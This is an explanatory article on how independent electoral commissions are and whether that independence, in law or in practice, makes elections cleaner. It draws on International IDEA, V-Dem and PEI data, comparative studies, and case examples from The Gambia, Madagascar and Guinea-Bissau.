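# Independence of electoral management bodies and its effect on election integrity

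## What does an electoral management body do, and what makes one independent?

An electoral management body is the institution, or set of institutions, that runs or supervises a country's elections. In English it is commonly called an election commission, or commission for short, though other titles include electoral council, electoral tribunal and department of elections. In some countries it is a section of a government ministry.

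Running elections creates a conflict of interest for politicians. Legislators write the election laws and fund the ballot papers, polling stations and staff, and most of them hope to win the next election. Ministers, who can also lose office at the polls, direct the civil servants who might run elections in place of a commission. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body that supports democracy abroad, says in *When to Engage with an Electoral Management Body* (2025) that the temptation to interfere may be especially strong where a commission controls voter registration or electoral boundaries, because both can shift a result. A government can interfere openly by setting the commission's priorities, or indirectly through the commission's budget, appointments and internal structure.

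The usual remedy is to make the commission independent of the government. Whether that helps depends largely on the kind of independence, because a commission can have one kind without another.

### The work of running an election

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, publishes the standard handbook on the subject. Catt, Ellis and colleagues (2014), in *Electoral Management Design*, define an electoral management body as one with legal responsibility for some or all of five tasks:

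- deciding who is eligible to vote;
- receiving and validating the nominations of parties and candidates;
- conducting the polling;
- counting the votes;
- tabulating them, which means adding up the separate counts into an overall result.

Many commissions have further duties, such as keeping the voter register, drawing constituency boundaries, policing party finance, monitoring the media or hearing complaints. A body with only these duties falls outside the definition. Catt and colleagues therefore exclude the US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law but has no part in the polling or the count.

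The division of labour matters because an honest count does little to protect an election if someone else has already tampered with the voter roll. In Colombia, a separate National Registration Office updates the roll, and in Australia, separate committees redraw electoral boundaries. In such countries, assessing the commission's independence covers only some of the bodies that run elections.

*The Rise of Electoral Management Bodies* (Langford, Schiel and Wilson, 2022) divides the work differently, following the political scientists Mozaffar and Schedler, into making the rules (boundaries, timetables, the franchise, limits on money), applying them, and judging disputes and certifying the result. If a candidate needs a thousand signatures to stand, for example, parliament or a commission with regulatory powers sets the number, an official checks the signatures, and a court or tribunal rules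 on any complaint from a rejected candidate. Under a government ministry, election officials normally only apply rules. Independent commissions can usually also write detailed regulations within the law, and a few bodies, such as Costa Rica's electoral tribunal, settle disputes with full judicial power as well. Giving all three jobs to one such body keeps the government out of them, but if a party gains control of the body, the losers have nowhere else to take their complaint.

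### Three models, and some countries that fit them badly

International IDEA sorts countries into three models according to who runs the election.

India uses the independent model, in which the commission is separate from the executive, its members hold no government post while they serve, and it manages its own budget. A commission of this kind may still answer to the legislature, the courts or the head of state. The Election Commission of India is established by the constitution and directs state elections through chief electoral officers, senior civil servants whom it appoints. Its formal separation from government is limited. Joseph (2021), in *Independence in Electoral Management*, a shorter International IDEA guide, points out that the legislature approves the commission's budget every year and that the Ministry of Law and Justice pays out the money.

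Denmark uses the governmental model, in which a ministry, local authorities or both organise the vote. A minister or civil servant is in charge, the money comes from an ordinary ministry or local budget, and there are normally no commissioners, only staff. Questions about how to appoint commissioners or protect them from dismissal therefore hardly arise.

The Netherlands uses the mixed model, which pairs an independent supervisory or policy body with a government department that does most of the practical work. The Dutch Electoral Council registers parties and candidates, determines the final results and advises on electoral law. The interior ministry and the municipalities produce the voting materials and organise the voting. The ministry also appoints the council's seven members through open recruitment, but the law lets them act without the ministry's direction.

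The powers of the independent body in mixed systems vary widely. Catt and colleagues report that in some older versions it was little more than an official observer. Mali was at the other extreme when they described it in 2014. A ministry organised elections there, while an independent commission and the Constitutional Court each tabulated the results separately.

Other countries fit the scheme less neatly. Brazil gives its elections to a specialised branch of the judiciary, whose courts both administer the vote and rule on disputes about it. Peru splits the work between three bodies with constitutional standing: one organises elections, another administers electoral justice, and a third keeps the civil registry and the electoral roll. None of the three belongs to the executive, so Peru counts as independent, but its system has little in common with India's single commission. Scholars classify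 Britain differently. Catt and colleagues class it as governmental for elections because local authorities run them, while Joseph uses it to illustrate a mixture of models, giving weight to the Electoral Commission, which regulates party finance.

### Independent in law, independent in practice, impartial, capable

The models describe legal arrangements that establish formal (de jure) independence, which is independence from government as set out in constitutions and laws. Independence in practice (de facto independence) is how far the commission applies the rules without pressure from the government or a party.

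Many countries have electoral commissions that are independent in law but have little independence in practice. Joseph lists Egypt and Syria among the states that moved from the governmental to the independent model between 2006 and 2014. *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2025* (Garnett, James and Caal-Lam, 2025), which collects experts' ratings of national elections, puts Egypt's most recent one at 11 out of 100 and Syria's at 14. Those scores cover the whole election, not just the commission, but it is hard to see how a commission free to enforce fair rules could have presided over either. Hungary shows one way the law can fall short. Parliament chose the members of the National Election Commission by a two-thirds vote, a rule that normally forces the government to bargain with the opposition, but the ruling coalition held two-thirds of the seats and did not need the opposition's votes.

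The ACE Project, an online library on election administration, titles its case study of Sweden "Governmental in Form, Independent in Practice", and Sweden is the standard example of this arrangement. Local authorities run the polls, and a national authority is responsible for printing ballots, distributing seats and announcing results.

Impartiality, a separate matter, means treating all parties and voters alike. A commission can do this even if none of its members is neutral. After 1989, many countries in Central and Eastern Europe filled their commissions with party nominees. Joseph explains that they did so because the old secret police had left informers everywhere and respected people without political ties were hard to find. The parties' representatives watched each other, and if the balance is right, no party can turn a decision in its own favour, so the commission acts impartially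 even though its members are partisan. This arrangement can go wrong, as it did in Guinea in 1999. The supervisory body was outside the executive, but its majority and opposition representatives disagreed about how it should supervise the election, and its effectiveness was in serious doubt. A commission free of the government may also favour the opposition, or whichever party its members prefer.

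Capacity is the staff, money, skill and systems that a commission needs to deliver an election. WFD notes that independent commissions sometimes lack the skills and budget to manage a contest well. Capable commissions, in turn, are not always independent. Langford and colleagues find that in Asia 17 states have commissions with adequate or nearly adequate capacity, while 13 have commissions that experts rate as autonomous or nearly so, the reverse of the pattern in other democratising regions. Voters can also mistake a lack of capacity for a lack of impartiality. When ballot papers arrive late in an opposition stronghold, voters cannot easily tell whether a lorry broke down or someone delayed the papers on purpose, and in countries with a history of rigged elections many will assume the delay was deliberate.

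### How researchers score commissions

International IDEA's database records the legal model of electoral management bodies. Its criteria include whether the body sits inside or outside the executive, whom it reports to, who its members are and who controls its budget. Readers can check most of this against statutes and constitutions, which is an advantage, but the database was not designed to show whether those laws are obeyed.

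For independence in practice, most researchers turn to Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a dataset that rests largely on the judgement of country experts. V-Dem asks them whether the commission has autonomy from government to apply election laws and administrative rules impartially in national elections. They choose one of five answers, which in substance run as follows:

- 0: the government, the military or some other ruling body controls the commission;
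- 1: the commission has some autonomy, but it sides with the rulers on the issues that can decide an election;
- 2: the commission has some autonomy and shows some bias, with an unclear effect on the outcome;
- 3: the commission is autonomous and impartial almost all the time, and any influence from the rulers is too minor to affect who wins;
- 4: the commission is autonomous and applies the law impartially.

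A parallel question, also with five answers, asks whether the commission has enough staff and resources to run a national election well.

A statistical model then combines the experts' answers, allowing for differences in how reliable they are and how strictly they use the scale. It produces a continuous score, usually between −4 and 4. New experts join every year and existing ones may revise old ratings, so the scores change somewhat between releases. For this reason, V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) warns users against comparing absolute index values from different releases.

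Every answer above zero on the autonomy question mixes autonomy with impartiality, so a commission that was free of the government but biased towards the opposition would have no obvious place on the scale. The autonomy rating is also one of the eight main expert-rated components of V-Dem's clean elections index, a common measure of election integrity, and the commission's capacity is another. Researchers who correlate autonomy with that index are therefore partly correlating the rating with itself.

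The Perceptions of Electoral Integrity survey (PEI) also relies on experts, who are academics assessing a particular national election. Their assessments cover eleven stages, from the election laws to the conduct of the authorities, and produce an overall index from 0 to 100. In *The Perceptions of Electoral Integrity questionnaire*, the Electoral Integrity Project asks the experts to assess four statements about the authorities: that they were impartial, distributed information to citizens, allowed public scrutiny and performed well. None mentions independence, so PEI comes closer to measuring impartiality and performance, and a Danish-style ministry can score as highly as any commission. Denmark's latest election scores 87, the Netherlands' 81 and India's 52. The project added questions and changed how it calculates the overall index in its tenth release, according to the *Year in Elections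 PEI 10 Report*, so index values in older studies may not match the current ones.

### The spread of the independent model

The countries that held the first democratic elections had a national ministry run them and, according to Joseph, thought little, if at all, about its neutrality. Canada set up Elections Canada in 1920. India's 1949 constitution was the first post-colonial constitution to include an electoral commission. Most of the growth in the number of these bodies came later, as colonies became independent and dictatorships in Latin America and Eastern Europe fell. Many of the new democracies had weak courts and little experience of party competition, and few people there would have trusted an interior ministry to run elections.

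Langford and colleagues found that the number of constitutions providing for independent electoral oversight by a commission, a court or both rose from 11 in 1950 to 75 in 2013. The increase accelerated in the late 1970s. Latin America accounted for much of the early growth, and sub-Saharan Africa for much of the growth in the 1990s. These figures understate the number of independent commissions, since a country can create one by ordinary statute, as Australia, Canada and New Zealand did.

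By 2019, 130 states, over 63%, used the independent model, up from 113 in 2006. It was the most common model in every region, among autocracies as well as democracies. The number of non-democracies with an independent commission fell from 49 in 2014 to 40 in 2019, but this probably reflects changes in which countries count as democracies, or revisions to the data, rather than autocrats abandoning the model. Joseph found 17 changes of model between 2006 and 2021, all to the independent model.

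The share of countries using each model changed little between 2014 and 2021. In International IDEA's 2014 survey of 217 countries and territories, 63% used the independent model, 23% the governmental and 12% the mixed. In September 2021 the figures were 63.7%, 20.5% and 13.5%, and only Nauru, Oman and the Central African Republic had switched models in between. As of that date, the last country to switch from an independent to a governmental model was the Czech Republic, in 1995.

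The model has spread without a matching rise in independence in practice. Langford and colleagues plot V-Dem's ratings from 1950 to 2019 and find a clear upward trend in capacity but no comparable one in autonomy. Across countries, the legal model and the autonomy rating correlate at only 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. Autonomy correlates far more strongly with judicial independence, at 0.78. I would treat the 0.08 as approximate, because the data on models cover only a few years.

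Another part of the explanation is that different kinds of countries use different models. Governmental systems are typical of long-established democracies, where officials often have autonomy that electoral law doesn't give them. Many independent commissions operate under governments that allow them very little autonomy.

### What international standards require

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, guarantees the right to vote in genuine elections. In 1996 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained what this involves in its General Comment 25. Paragraph 20 calls for an independent electoral authority to supervise the process and ensure that it is fair, impartial and lawful. Because the authority's role is to supervise, a country can leave the practical work to a ministry, as the Netherlands does, and still have an independent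 authority over it. Joseph reads the paragraph similarly, saying that states need not set up a structurally separate commission but must organise elections independently of the government.

It is less clear how binding this is. Joseph says the comment creates a legally binding obligation, but a few paragraphs later describes international standards in general as voluntary commitments. The more common view is that the treaty binds the states that ratify it, while the comment is an authoritative interpretation that is not itself binding.

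The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, adopted its Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters in 2002. The code requires an impartial body to apply electoral law in every case. But it requires states to set up independent and impartial commissions, from the national level down to the polling station, only where there is no longstanding tradition of administrative authorities' independence from those in power. Denmark and Sweden can keep their governmental systems under this exception. The guideline doesn't specify how long or how solid the tradition has to be, which leaves some room for a government to overstate the independence of its own administration.

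The African Union adopted the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance in 2007. Article 17 commits every state party to establish and strengthen independent and impartial national electoral bodies, regardless of its civil service's record.

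## Do countries with formally independent commissions hold cleaner elections?

Researchers disagree, and their answers depend heavily on which countries they compare. Van Ham and Garnett's *Building Better Electoral Management* reviewed the earlier research. Studies confined to Latin America or Africa reported better elections under independent commissions, while studies of the whole world reported either a very weak relationship or a negative one, meaning that countries with independent commissions held worse elections.

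Both results can be accurate. The countries in a regional study have broadly similar histories, while a global study includes both Denmark, where a ministry runs clean elections, and Egypt, where a commission runs very poor ones. Researchers also define an independent commission differently, and some of the strongest results concern commissions that were independent in practice as well as in law.

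### Latin America and Africa

The main positive evidence comes from Hartlyn, McCoy and Mustillo's *La importancia de la gobernanza electoral y la calidad de las elecciones* (2009), the Spanish version of a 2008 English article. The study covers 104 presidential elections in 19 countries through April 2003. Coverage of each country starts in 1980 or with its first election that included the main opposition parties, whichever came later.

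They sorted the elections into three grades, relying mostly on observers' reports and then asking country experts to check the grades. An acceptable election was broadly fair and technically sound. A flawed one had serious faults that did not change who won the presidency. An unacceptable one had faults grave enough to discredit the process or keep the result from reflecting the will of the voters.

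They then grouped the commissions by their ties to political parties and estimated how likely an acceptable election was under each kind:

- 48% where one party, usually the governing one, had enough members to take most decisions alone;
- 85% where several parties had members and none could decide alone;
- 98% where the members were professionals chosen on merit.

These figures are for an otherwise average election in which neither the president nor the governing party is standing. They account for national income, corruption, the margin of victory and the country's level of democracy in the previous year. A fourth group, which combined party nominees with independents as Uruguay did, covered only about six elections and did not differ clearly from the one-party group.

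The percentages are less precise than they look. If the 48% is treated as exact, the published standard errors imply a range of roughly 71% to almost 100% for professional commissions and about 48% to 97% for multi-party ones, so the data are barely compatible with multi-party commissions having no benefit. Still, the individual cases support the broad finding. Only three elections under professional commissions were flawed: Haiti's in 1990, Peru's in 1995 and Venezuela's in July 2000. Haiti's commission lacked technical capacity, and Venezuela's had been in place for only two months.

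Hartlyn and colleagues grouped commissions by who appointed the members and by how independent those members seemed when they took office. A commission with excellent statutes would count as dominated by one party if the president had filled its seats with loyalists. The 98% therefore applies to commissions that already seemed independent in practice, and cannot be attributed to the law alone.

Hartlyn and colleagues built a second, purely legal index from constitutions and statutes. Commissions could receive up to eight points for their appointment procedure. Those chosen by a single legislative chamber scored lowest, scores rose as more branches of government took part, and procedures led by judges or civic groups scored highest. Commissions could receive up to two more points depending on whether their members' terms outlasted those of the politicians who appointed them.

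On its own, the appointment score had no significant relationship with the quality of elections. It became significant only when the researchers allowed its effect to vary with corruption. More independent appointment procedures went with better elections where corruption was low, but this relationship weakened as corruption rose. Terms of office had no significant effect by themselves.

Peru had the highest legal score in the sample, ten out of ten, yet by 2000, under President Alberto Fujimori, one party dominated its commission. Venezuela improved its selection rules considerably in the late 1990s, but its commission became politicised again under Hugo Chávez.

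Elections also tended to be worse when the sitting president ran. Of the elections in which a sitting president ran and won, 71% were flawed or unacceptable, compared with 15% of those in which the governing party lost power or put up no candidate. Some of that gap arises because rigging helps presidents win, but a president's candidacy, whether or not it succeeded, still raised the risk of an unacceptable election after Hartlyn and colleagues controlled for the type of commission.

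*Trust in elections and the institutional design of electoral authorities* (Rosas, 2010) measures confidence in elections rather than their quality, comparing surveys of legislators and citizens across Latin America. Legislators had more confidence in elections where the commission was autonomous from politics, but the effect was muted among citizens. One plausible reason is that legislators deal with commissioners and know who appointed them, while most voters do not.

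The International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), which assists election authorities, studied 18 Latin American countries. *Election Management Bodies and Public Confidence in Elections* reports that citizens there have greater confidence in commissions that are non-partisan and independent. This finding concerns confidence in the commission, whereas Rosas examined confidence in the election, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. A voter can respect the commissioners while believing that vote buying or biased television decided the result.

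Confidence in an election is an imperfect guide to how clean it was. Losing politicians sometimes allege fraud to protect their position in their own party, as some scholars think happened in Mexico in 1994 and Nicaragua in 1996. In Paraguay in 1989, the losing parties seem to have judged the election less harshly than independent observers did.

The evidence from Africa is thinner. Van Ham and Garnett cite two studies, by Fall and colleagues (2012) and Hamberg and Erlich (2013), as finding that independent commissions improved elections there. Birch and Van Ham's *Getting away with foul play* (2017) also cites Hamberg and Erlich, but as evidence that many formally independent commissions have failed to act professionally. These readings are compatible, since commissions could help on average even if many fail.

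### Worldwide comparisons

The best-known negative result concerns voters' opinions. *Electoral institutions and popular confidence in electoral processes* (Birch, 2008) used surveys from 28 elections in the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, which asks voters in many countries the same questions. Its models separated the influence of voters' own characteristics from that of their country's institutions. Voters were more likely to think their election fair under proportional representation and where the state funded parties, but less likely where the commission was formally independent.

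The comparison of institutions rests on 28 elections, however many voters answered the surveys, so a few unusual countries could have strongly influenced the result. Like all research on confidence in elections, it is also weakened by the possibility that a country set up its commission because voters already distrusted elections, and that this distrust outlasted the reform.

Later global studies looked at election quality directly and reached similar conclusions. According to Birch and Van Ham, both Birch's *Electoral Malpractice* (2011) and Pippa Norris's *Why Elections Fail* (2015) found that formal independence mattered much less than whether officials were impartial in practice. Birch and Van Ham's own study of 1,047 elections found no clear benefit from formal independence.

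Langford and colleagues studied 153 states over a longer period, from 1950 to 2019. They found no significant relationship between constitutional provision for independent oversight and concern about the freedom and fairness of elections. In one statistical model, countries with such provision had slightly more election violence, but the evidence was weak and the relationship disappeared when they allowed it to differ between democracies and other regimes. In a separate check, the type of electoral management had no effect on either concern or violence.

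A worldwide average can hide large differences between settings. Van Ham and Lindberg's *When Guardians Matter Most* (2015) examines the conditions under which a commission's design affects election integrity. James, Garnett and Campion, in *Academic Research on EMB Independence*, list that article among the early studies that together gave mixed results. The corruption finding from Latin America is one example of a condition that matters, and it is discouraging for reformers because good appointment rules seemed to help least in the countries that most needed help.

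### Does the law produce independence in practice?

Van Ham and Garnett blamed much of the conflict between studies on crude data. Most researchers had used International IDEA's three models, which put commissions picked by the president in the same category as commissions drawn from a panel of judges. Independent commissions can also differ in who controls their budget and what powers they have. If only some of these arrangements help, a comparison that groups them all together will understate the benefit of those that do.

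To get finer data, researchers surveyed the commissions themselves, covering 78 organisations in 72 countries between July 2016 and October 2017, in collaboration with the Venice Commission and the Association of World Election Bodies. In *Building impartial electoral management?* (2019), Van Ham and Garnett used the survey to study how legal design affects independence in practice and, through it, election integrity.

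Van Ham and Garnett found that legal independence has a small effect on how independently commissions operate. James and colleagues also summarise the analysis as showing that formal independence affected independence in practice. Democratic Audit's *Who runs elections and how can they be improved* (2019), which van Ham and Garnett wrote with two colleagues, describes the link as weak. Elections had significantly higher integrity where commissions operated independently in practice, but legal design was a poor predictor of which commissions did so. The researchers concluded that changing the design should probably be only one of several measures governments use to make a commission independent.

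A weak link between legal independence and independence in practice makes any effect of the law on elections hard to detect. In an invented example, legal independence correlates at 0.2 with independence in practice, which correlates at 0.6 with election integrity. If the law works only through practice, its correlation with integrity is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. A researcher would need about 540 independent cases for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small at the usual significance level, but the world has only about 200 countries. Repeated elections in the same country add less information than new countries would, because the laws and habits barely change between them.

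A more recent study tries to say which legal features matter. Nascimento (2026), in *Do Formal rules matter*, combined a later round of the survey with V-Dem's autonomy ratings and PEI scores for 157 national elections. The first step was to estimate how three legal features relate to autonomy in practice, which V-Dem usually scores between −4 and 4:

- formal supervision by political parties went with a rating 0.40 points lower;
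- secure tenure for the head of the commission went with a rating 0.20 points higher;
- formal government control went with a rating 0.50 points higher, the opposite of what Nascimento expected.

All three figures are small compared with the figure for a country's general level of democracy. A difference of 0.4 between two countries on V-Dem's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a difference of about 2.1 points in autonomy, five times the figure for party supervision. That comparison is partly circular because the autonomy rating is also used to calculate the democracy index.

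The row labels in the article's regression table also do not match the text and seem to have slipped by one line; the three figures above follow the text. For the second step, from autonomy to election integrity, the text reports a strong positive coefficient of 6.04 that is not in the table, so this result needs checking before anyone relies on it. The surprising sign on government control is easier to believe, since one would expect it if well-governed countries tend to leave elections to ministries.

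### Why raw comparisons mislead

Crude categories and the weak link between formal independence and independence in practice can explain why many studies find almost no effect. These problems would normally shrink a real benefit towards zero, but they do not readily explain why some researchers find that countries with commissions do worse. The likely reason is that these countries differ from the others in some way that also affects their elections.

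The governmental model is typical of long-established democracies, while emerging democracies increasingly set up independent bodies to build public trust, according to an International IDEA text quoted by the Carter Center, a US organisation that observes elections.

Outside advice reinforces the pattern. International IDEA's *Electoral Management during Transition* suggests that the independent model may suit most countries in transition best. Countries with a history of bad elections are therefore more likely to have a commission and more likely to hold bad elections again, whatever the commission does.

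An invented example shows how misleading the result can be. Twenty countries have integrity scores from 0 to 100, and having a commission raises a country's score by exactly five points.

| Kind of country | Ministry runs elections | Commission runs elections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old democracy with trusted officials | 8 countries, each scoring 80 | 2 countries, each scoring 85 | +5 |
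| Newer democracy with a record of rigging | 2 countries, each scoring 45 | 8 countries, each scoring 50 | +5 |
| Average across both kinds | 73 | 57 | −16 |

The ten countries with ministries average 73, because eight of them are old democracies. The ten with commissions average 57, because eight of them have a record of rigging. Abolishing the commissions in those eight troubled countries would lower each country's score by five points. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that commissions lower scores by 16 points, and might advise the eight to abolish theirs. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

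Comparing countries within each row of the table gives the right answer of five points. This is harder in reality because nobody can directly observe which row a country belongs in. The rows differ in something like officials' habit of obeying the law when it hurts the government. Researchers use substitutes such as national income, corruption ratings or an overall democracy score, and each captures only part of that habit.

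Some substitutes also remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. Hartlyn and colleagues controlled for each country's democracy score in the year before the election. If a commission had already made the previous election cleaner and so raised that score, their estimate would leave out some of the commission's benefit.

The table also suggests why regional studies tend to be more favourable. Few long-established democracies in Latin America or Africa leave elections to a ministry, so a study of either region comes close to examining only the second row. The Latin American study had the further advantage of comparing commissions with different kinds of members, without a separate category for ministries. Its headline figures therefore don't show whether a country should replace a ministry with a commission.

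Selection can also make commissions look more effective than they are. In Mexico, after many people rejected the 1988 election, opposition parties, civic groups and dissidents within the ruling party kept pressing for reform, with support from abroad. Their pressure gradually opened up political life and produced a professional, independent commission, which helped to run the widely accepted presidential election of 2000. Some of the improvement would probably have come without the commission, because the people who demanded the commission were also watching the government more closely. A study that credited the commission with all of the improvement would overstate what the same law could do in a country with no such movement.

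The overall bias could therefore run in either direction, although in worldwide comparisons the largest source of bias seems likely to be that ministry-run elections are found mostly in old, stable democracies. A negative correlation in such data is poor evidence that commissions do harm. The positive regional results deserve more weight, though the strongest of them depends on who actually sat on the commissions.

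### Comparing countries before and after a switch

A better test would follow countries that moved from a ministry to a commission and compare their elections before and after. Lasting differences between countries in wealth, history or legal tradition could not then explain the result. The test would also need similar countries that kept their ministries, to account for changes that affected all the countries. If election integrity scores rose from 45 to 53 in the countries that switched and from 45 to 48 in the others, the estimated effect would be five points, because three of the eight points would probably have come anyway.

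The first obstacle is the small number of switches, only 17 between 2006 and 2021 by Joseph's count. Suppose integrity scores typically move by about 10 points between one election and the next for unrelated reasons. The average change across 17 switches would then have a standard error of about 2.4 points (10 divided by the square root of 17). A true benefit of five points would barely stand out from chance, even before accounting for uncertainty about the comparison countries.

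Some of the 17 would also make poor tests, including Egypt and Syria, where the rulers left little room for any commission to work, and Oman, which does not allow political parties. None of the 17 gave up an independent commission, so researchers cannot check whether elections deteriorate when a country does. Most of the switches had happened by 2014, and PEI began rating elections only in mid-2012, so few of these countries can have a PEI score from before the switch. V-Dem's ratings go back much further, but a researcher would first have to remove the autonomy rating from the measure of clean elections.

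The timing of reforms also makes their effect hard to measure. Countries often reform after an unusually bad election, and the next one is likely to be better even if the reform achieves nothing, because elections that bad are rare. New commissions tend to arrive alongside other changes, such as a new constitution, a peace agreement or foreign observers. If all of them begin in the same year, even a careful comparison will measure their combined effect.

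Dozens of countries have added a constitutional clause on independent election oversight since 1950, which gives researchers more cases to study. Langford and colleagues repeated their analysis with fixed effects, which, when applied to countries, compare each country with itself in other years. The findings largely matched their main results, which showed no clear improvement from constitutional independence. This analysis is closer to a before-and-after test than most studies are, but a new clause sometimes only confirms a commission that already existed under ordinary law, and there is no reason to expect elections to change in those cases.

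Nascimento's study compares countries, so it also has the selection problem. A more promising approach would be to study smaller reforms within existing commissions, such as a new appointment procedure or a longer term of office, because a country can make these without changing its model. That requires detailed records of the same commissions at several dates. James and colleagues began a third round of their survey in January 2024, with partners including International IDEA and IFES, and hope to run it regularly.

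## How much does independence in practice matter, and how sure can we be?

Comparisons across many countries generally find cleaner elections where the commission acts independently of the government, whatever the law says about its independence. These comparisons cannot easily show how much of the difference the commission causes, because governments that leave a commission alone tend to leave judges and journalists alone too, and the experts who rate a commission's independence usually know how its elections turned out.

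### Comparing each country with itself

Birch and Van Ham ran the most thorough test, on 1,047 national elections in 156 countries between 1990 and 2012. They needed a measure of clean elections that did not include the electoral commission, so they averaged V-Dem experts' ratings of four problems: vote buying, intimidation by the government, violence, and other irregularities such as ballot stuffing. The average runs from 0, where these problems are widespread, to 4, where they are absent. Although it leaves out the commission and the media, it correlates at 0.86 with V-Dem's overall rating of election integrity.

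They also rescaled V-Dem's autonomy rating to run from 0 to 4. The experts judged the commission independent and impartial in 29% of the elections and almost so in another 31%. In 24% the commission was biased or plainly under the government's control, and the remaining 16% were ambiguous.

Formal independence showed no clear benefit (its coefficient was negative but not significant), while independence in practice had a strong effect. Moving from the lowest autonomy rating to the highest was associated with a gain of 1.3 points in integrity, about 32% of the scale. Few countries ever improve that much, and a more realistic gain of one point in autonomy would be associated with a gain of about a third of a point in integrity.

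The 1.3-point figure comes from a fixed-effects model, which compares each country only with itself by subtracting the country's average from each of its figures. Suppose a commission scored 1, 2 and 3 for autonomy at three successive elections, and the elections scored 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 for integrity. After the subtraction, the autonomy scores become −1, 0 and 1, and the integrity scores become −0.3, 0 and 0.3, so a one-point rise in autonomy goes with a 0.3-point rise in integrity. The model pools such changes across all the countries to produce the overall estimate. The subtraction removes anything about a country that stayed the same throughout the period, such as Denmark's long record of trustworthy officials.

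Richer countries held cleaner elections, but there was no clear sign that a country's elections became cleaner as it grew richer. Greater autonomy of the electoral management body, however, was associated with cleaner elections even within the same country over time.

Birch and Van Ham could not apply that test to formal independence, because it requires a measure that changes over time and they had only one record of each country's legal model, from 2006. Their finding on formal independence therefore rests on comparisons between countries, with the selection problems these bring. When they left out the established democracies, countries with formally independent commissions held cleaner elections than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

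Fixed effects also cannot separate the commission's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. Birch and Van Ham's model controls for the freedom of the press, the courts and civic groups, but not for the general level of democracy, because that overlaps too heavily with election integrity. Democratisation in general therefore probably accounts for some of the 1.3 points.

### When other institutions do the commission's work

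An election can be free and fair even when the commission is weak. Experts rated 35% of the elections where the commission's autonomy was ambiguous or worse as free and fair. Birch and Van Ham argue that three other institutions can protect the integrity of an election. Courts can overrule the commission, the media can publicise fraud, and civic groups can observe the polls and collect evidence for journalists and lawyers to use.

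The ratings of all three come from a separate human rights dataset, which grades each on three levels. The rating for civic groups is based on general freedom of assembly and association, because no dataset recorded which countries had organisations working on elections.

All three went with cleaner elections. To find out whether they could stand in for a commission, Birch and Van Ham added an interaction term, which lets the effect of one thing depend on the level of another. For the media, and leaving out the other variables, the model looks like this:

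integrity = a × autonomy + m × media freedom − c × (autonomy × media freedom)

One extra step of media freedom then adds m − c × autonomy. The gain is largest under a commission with no autonomy and shrinks as autonomy rises. The estimates followed this pattern for all three institutions, but the effects faded at different points on the autonomy scale:

- independent courts had no significant effect once autonomy reached about 2, where ambiguous commissions give way to nearly autonomous ones;
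- free civic groups stopped mattering at about the same level, and had a somewhat weaker effect below it;
- free media still had a significant effect until autonomy reached about 3.

About 34% of the elections had a commission that scored below 2, and 57% had one that scored below 3, so these results do not depend on a few unusual cases.

By the same formula, one extra step of autonomy adds a − c × media freedom, which is largest where the press is least free. Birch and Van Ham stress that other institutions can make up for a weak commission, but the same coefficients imply that an independent commission does the most good where those institutions are missing.

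The pattern could also arise partly because the scale stops at 4, so an election that already scores close to 4 cannot improve much. If most elections under autonomous commissions score that high, a free press will seem to add nothing even if it deters fraud.

The result for civic groups is the least secure. It lost significance when Birch and Van Ham replaced their measures with V-Dem's, and again when they added elections from before 1990. The result for courts weakened but remained significant in a check on whether particular countries were driving it. The media result held up in every check. Partly independent courts and partly free civic groups did not significantly improve elections, but a partly free press did.

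### The Gambia, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau

Birch and Van Ham illustrate each substitute with an African country. They chose countries that fit the argument, so we can learn from the cases how substitution might work, but not how often it does.

In The Gambia, Yahya Jammeh took power in a coup in 1994 and won the presidential election two years later. Under the new constitution, the president chose the members of the electoral commission, whose autonomy rating rarely rose above 1.5 after that. The government harassed newspapers and suppressed civic groups, but the courts kept some independence. In 2005, the commission decided to let people with a valid voter's card vote in four by-elections even if their names were missing from the main register. Four opposition leaders went to court, and the High Court stopped the practice the day before polling because it could enable fraud. National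 elections scored fairly well for integrity between 2002 and 2011, then deteriorated.

The judges' ruling is only indirect evidence about those scores, because it concerned by-elections, which are not in the data. The scores are also easy to misread. Jammeh's party won comfortably while his government threatened to close independent newspapers, and none of the four problems in the integrity measure would directly capture those threats.

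Madagascar's commission scored below 1.3 for autonomy from 1990 to 2009, yet all seven elections Birch and Van Ham list from those years scored above 2 for integrity. Private radio stations, which the opposition used vigorously from 1991, helped the protest movement that ended Didier Ratsiraka's 17-year rule. He won the presidency back in 1996. After the 2001 presidential election, his challenger, Marc Ravalomanana, claimed outright victory, while Ratsiraka insisted on a second round. Months of protests, some of them violent, followed before Ratsiraka fled abroad. Independent media probably helped force him out, but they worked so closely with churches and the opposition that nobody can isolate their contribution. A commission that both sides trusted might have settled the result without the violence.

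Guinea-Bissau had coups in 1998, 2003 and 2012, weak courts, and an electoral commission whose rating fell into the lower half of the scale after 1994. Its elections still averaged 2.43 for integrity. In 2005 a coalition of about 40 civic organisations campaigned for a peaceful election and observed it informally, because the law did not provide for domestic observers. European Union observers commended the coalition, and in 2009 they again praised civic groups for helping to reduce violence and shortages of material. This is a respectable record for a very poor country, but the case illustrates the part of the argument with the weakest statistical support.

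### Violence, disputed elections and capacity

Langford and colleagues took their outcomes from a different dataset, which records whether an election involved widespread violence or aroused widespread concern about its freedom and fairness. They found less concern where V-Dem rated the commission as more autonomous. They report this in their abstract, but in their conclusion they write that only capacity appears to increase confidence in elections. This looks like a slip, because the coefficient for autonomy was significant at the 1% level.

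For violence, autonomy made a difference only when they let its effect vary between democracies and other regimes. Capacity had the same pattern and a larger effect. These are their predicted rates as a commission improves from the bottom of the scale to the world average:

| Improvement in the commission | Problem at the election | Democracies | Other regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, from none to average | Widespread violence | 55% to 44% | 22% to 22% |
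| Capacity, from none to average | Widespread violence | 72% to 32% | 24% to 22% |
| Capacity, from none to average | Widespread concern about fairness | 70% to 42% | 54% to 44% |

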